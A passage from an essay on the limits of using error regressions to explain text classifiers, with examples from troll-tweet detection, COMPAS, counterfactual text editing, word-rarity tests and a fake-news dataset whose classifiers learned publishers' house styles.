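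But tweet length could produce the same pattern. A tweet of 12 words has 66 word pairs, and one of 8 words has 28. With more pairs, the highest similarity tends to be higher and the lowest lower. The longer congressional tweets would therefore show more extreme values even if both groups combined words in the same way. Comparing tweets with equal numbers of words would show whether length explains the pattern.

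These results also don't justify the original inference. Monakhov had dropped the cosine-similarity features from the regression because they did not help predict which tweets the detector classified correctly. A difference in word similarity may distinguish troll tweets from congressional ones without making them easier for this detector to classify.

The 2020 article offers better evidence about troll writing, because it compares the groups without relying on a network's errors and takes tweet length into account. Its measure is

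q = (w/W)/(p/P)

where w/W is the share of words in a group of tweets that are repeated and p/P is the share of word pairs that are repeated. If 15% of the words but only 1% of the pairs recur, q is 15. Trolls had higher values, as one would expect of people who put the same words into new contexts. With groups of 50 tweets, a method based on q recognised 92% of the troll groups and 88% of the genuine ones.

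It is less clear that the pattern is specific to trolls. The 2019 network labelled most of Donald Trump's tweets as troll tweets, which Monakhov had expected of a network that generalises well. The 2020 method labelled about 88% of the groups of Trump's tweets as genuine, and Monakhov had expected that too, because Trump has no need to hide the purpose of his tweets. The network and the 2020 method evidently don't measure the same thing. *Collective language creativity as a trade-off between priming and antipriming* reports that in a test on 180,000 reviews of mobile apps, Monakhov's method also flagged strictly negative one-star reviews as troll-like, though paid authors are unlikely to have written them. Either the method works only on tweets, or people who are not trolls can collectively produce the same pattern.

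### A good fit for the wrong reasons

A simple model can reproduce a complex system's outputs while using different information. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race even after adjusting for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model can give race a nonzero coefficient even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

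An error regression models whether a classifier's answers match the labels, so it describes how the classifier works even less directly than ProPublica's model, which described the program's own scores.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, objects more generally that conclusions from a fitted model are about that model's mechanism, and apply to the real mechanism only if the model imitates it well. Very different models often fit equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that analysts therefore could not determine which model generated the data.

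Breiman warns that logistic regression becomes unstable in this way when analysts delete the less important predictors, as stepwise selection does. An analyst can check for this by repeating the selection on many random resamples of the texts and counting how often each feature is kept. If word frequency is kept in half of the resamples and word length in the other half, the data do not support choosing one over the other to explain the errors.

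In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with highlighted content words more and so get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier decides. An error regression can likewise help people spot a classifier's errors without accurately reflecting its reasoning.

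Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using true labels to judge faithfulness, since an explanation should account for a model's wrong predictions just as well as its right ones. Correctness depends on the true label, so even if an error regression predicted correctness perfectly, that would not show that the regression is faithful.

The usual reply is that many uses of an error regression don't require it to be faithful to how the classifier works. If a classifier often mislabels short comments, a newspaper can send short comments to a moderator, whatever the reason for the errors. The reason matters when someone wants to prevent the errors, since asking writers to avoid rare words will reduce errors only if rare words cause them.

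Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. This is a sensible standard, but an error regression's fit alone doesn't show how faithful it is, so further tests are needed to show that it meets the standard.

### Testing a feature by editing texts

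The most direct test is to edit one feature of each text without changing its true label, then compare the classifier's predictions for the two versions. Both versions have the same author and topic, so neither can explain a difference in predictions.

Suppose an analyst takes 200 unfavourable film reviews and replaces the word "boring" with the much rarer "soporific".

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
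|---|---|---|
| Original right | 164 | 16 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 16 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 10; McNemar's test, p = .012). If ordinary reviews with one such rare word were classified 15 points less accurately than other reviews, most of that gap would probably come from something other than the word itself, such as the subjects or the irony of reviewers who use words like "soporific".

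Replacing "boring" with "soporific" changes more than word frequency. "Soporific" is longer and more formal, has a slightly different meaning, and seldom appears next to "film". A language model may also split it into several tokens. As a control, the analyst can replace "boring" with another common word, such as "dull". If accuracy then falls by two points, only about four points of the original six-point drop can be due to rarity and the properties that come with it. Someone should also check that the labels are still correct for the edited reviews.

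Language models can edit thousands of texts, but they tend to make changes they weren't asked to make. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score the answers of other language models. They found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever it had been told to rewrite. To address this, they rewrote each text twice and compared the two rewrites.

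The same idea could apply to a classifier's log-odds for the true label. Suppose a review with a rare word and a typing error has log-odds of 1.0. The rewriting model replaces the rare word with a common one but also corrects the error, and the log-odds rise to 1.9. A second rewrite restores the rare word but not the error, and the log-odds fall to 1.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.9, which includes the effect of the correction. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.3, the effect of the word alone.

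Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives unbiased estimates under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the feature's effect. The method would fail if, for example, the rewriting model shortened sentences only when it inserted common words.

### Same association, different classifiers

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used edits to check whether classifiers rely on patterns in their training data. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In that task's training data, "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86). They point out that this association does not show that a classifier trained on the data uses the word.

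A language model proposed patterns of this kind as short programs that return true or false for any text. Ravuru and Srivastava kept those with a statistically reliable link to a label. For each pattern, they looked at texts where it was present but the associated label was wrong, and checked whether the classifier still chose that label unusually often. This check gives evidence about errors similar to that from an error regression, and they note that confounding could produce the same result.

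They therefore had GPT-4o remove the pattern from the texts without changing the relation between the sentences. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. They counted the classifier as relying on a pattern if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the associated label.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on only six, although both were trained on the same data. RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns linked to contradiction that influenced BERT. The test confirmed none of the patterns for classifiers of favourable and unfavourable reviews. An association in the data is therefore not enough to establish which classifier uses it, or whether any does. When a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o usually tried to remove them together, so some of the effect attributed to one pattern may come from another.

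Accuracy after an edit can also mislead. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) tested whether language models can still identify a writer's native language after another model has corrected or paraphrased the English text. After paraphrasing, GPT-4o still identified 48% of the Spanish speakers. But it also tended to answer "Spanish" when it was uncertain, so this figure may be weak evidence that traces of Spanish survived. Qwen3.6-Plus similarly tended to answer "Chinese". An analyst should therefore check which classes the classifier predicts before and after an edit, as well as how often it is right.

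### What word rarity does in controlled sentences

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested word rarity by generating new sentences instead of editing existing ones. They started from BLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". For each of BLiMP's 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, they generated 1,000 pairs with common nouns, verbs and adjectives, 1,000 with rare ones, and 1,000 with very rare ones. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of English, and the very rare ones at most about once in six million.

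A language model is right about a pair of sentences if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. In seven models without instruction training, sentences with rarer words were much less probable, but average accuracy fell only from 77.5% with common words to 76.0% with very rare ones. The drop ranged from 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 2.6 for Gemma-4-31B. Rare words made both sentences in a pair less probable but usually didn't change which one was more probable.

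The average is small, but there are large differences between contrasts. The table shows results for six of the models when White and Arase asked them directly whether each sentence was acceptable.

| What the model must judge | Accuracy with common words | Change with very rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun a word like "herself" can refer to | 90.5% | −17.9 points |
| Whether a verb can be passive | 91.4% | −15.1 points |
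| Whether a verb can leave out its object | 87.0% | −14.4 points |
| Whether a verb agrees with its subject despite a distracting noun | 82.3% | +5.0 points |

Rare words did the most harm when the answer depended on knowing a particular word. To reject "Splicers weren't flounced", for example, a model must know that "flounce" normally takes no object. Subject-verb agreement shows in the word endings, so a model can often judge it without knowing the words well. White and Arase suggest that rare words sometimes help by removing misleading associations between common words. An error regression with a single coefficient for word frequency would average over these cases and show almost no effect.

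Some of the models' loss in accuracy comes from the sentences themselves. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. For contrasts on which the models got worse, 97.7% of the speakers' decisions matched the intended answer with common words, but only 87.7% did with very rare ones. The speakers also said "cannot decide" twice as often with the very rare words. The models' accuracy on these pairs fell by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 counting only pairs for which at least two speakers chose the intended answer.

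Very rare words also seldom occur together. White and Arase checked whether word pairs from the sentences, such as a verb and its object, appeared in a large collection of American English. They found that 18% of the pairs never appeared when the words were common, compared with 86% when the words were very rare. But among sentences of the same kind and rarity, accuracy was only 2.2 points higher for those with the most familiar combinations than for those with the least familiar, so unfamiliar combinations explain little of the larger losses.

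White and Arase drew new sentences for each level of rarity, which is less strict than editing sentences one word at a time. Their results also can't be applied to Monakhov's network, which was much smaller and had a different task. But they do show that the effect of rare words can depend almost entirely on the classifier's task, so the large negative coefficient for rare words in the troll study needs to be tested separately.

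### Looking inside the network

Edits show what a network responds to, but not what it computes internally. To study its internal computation, researchers record its activations, the numbers that its layers pass on, and train a simple model to estimate a feature such as word rarity from them. If the estimates are accurate, the activations contain information about rarity, but the later layers may not use it. Researchers therefore also have to change the activations, for example by removing the part that varies with rarity, and check whether the predictions change.

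White and Arase leave the effect of rare words on internal representations to future work. Ravuru and Srivastava come a little closer to the question with Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on examples balanced for the patterns the network had relied on. If this reduces errors, the earlier layers must already have contained the information needed for better decisions, but the result does not show how those layers represent those patterns.

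### A fake-news detector that learned house style

Knowing exactly what a classifier responds to doesn't show that it has learned the intended task. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles on which researchers routinely report accuracies above 98%. All the real articles come from Reuters, and the fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged.

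The collection lists a subject for each article, and no subject occurs in both classes, so a classifier given only the subject was right every time. The agency's name also appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19% of the articles in an ordinary test set were exact copies of training articles. After Verma removed the subjects, the agency's name and the copies, the F1 score of a logistic regression on the articles' words fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. Even without the 1,000 words with the largest coefficients, it was still 0.93.

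The coefficients for "said" and the names of weekdays point to real news, while those for "video", "featured" and "getty", from the picture agency Getty Images, point to fake news. Verma explains this pattern by the publishers' house styles, since Reuters reports attribute statements and name the day, while websites credit their images. The coefficients are therefore not evidence that true stories in general quote their sources or that false ones rely on pictures.

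To test this, Verma took classifiers trained on the collection and ran them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as calling every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the articles, so the change in format may explain part of the failure.

A more powerful model did not solve the problem. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached an F1 score of 0.999 on a random test set. When Verma trained it on some subjects and tested it on others, the score fell to 0.26, compared with 0.81 for the best word-based model. Part of the drop came from a smaller share of fake articles and an unsuitable threshold, but DistilBERT also ranked the articles less well. Its score on validation articles from the training subjects was still above 0.999, so the usual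 checks would not have revealed the drop.

An error regression on this collection could look just as convincing. Suppose a detector is right on 99.5% of the real articles that contain "said" and on 95% of those that don't. The odds ratio is 10.5, and it would probably hold up on new articles from the same sources. Deleting "said" might also lead the detector to label more real articles as fake, which would confirm that the word affects its predictions. But the detector would still be recognising Reuters articles rather than determining whether articles are true.

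Verma traces the problem to the lack of true and false articles from the same publisher. Without them, training cannot separate a rule about truth from a rule about style. The troll study has the same weakness, since no author appears in both classes. A better comparison would use genuine tweets by ordinary Americans from the same months and on the same subjects. Testing the detector on subjects left out of training would also help. In Verma's study, testing on later articles barely lowered the scores, and only a change of subject or source exposed the problem.
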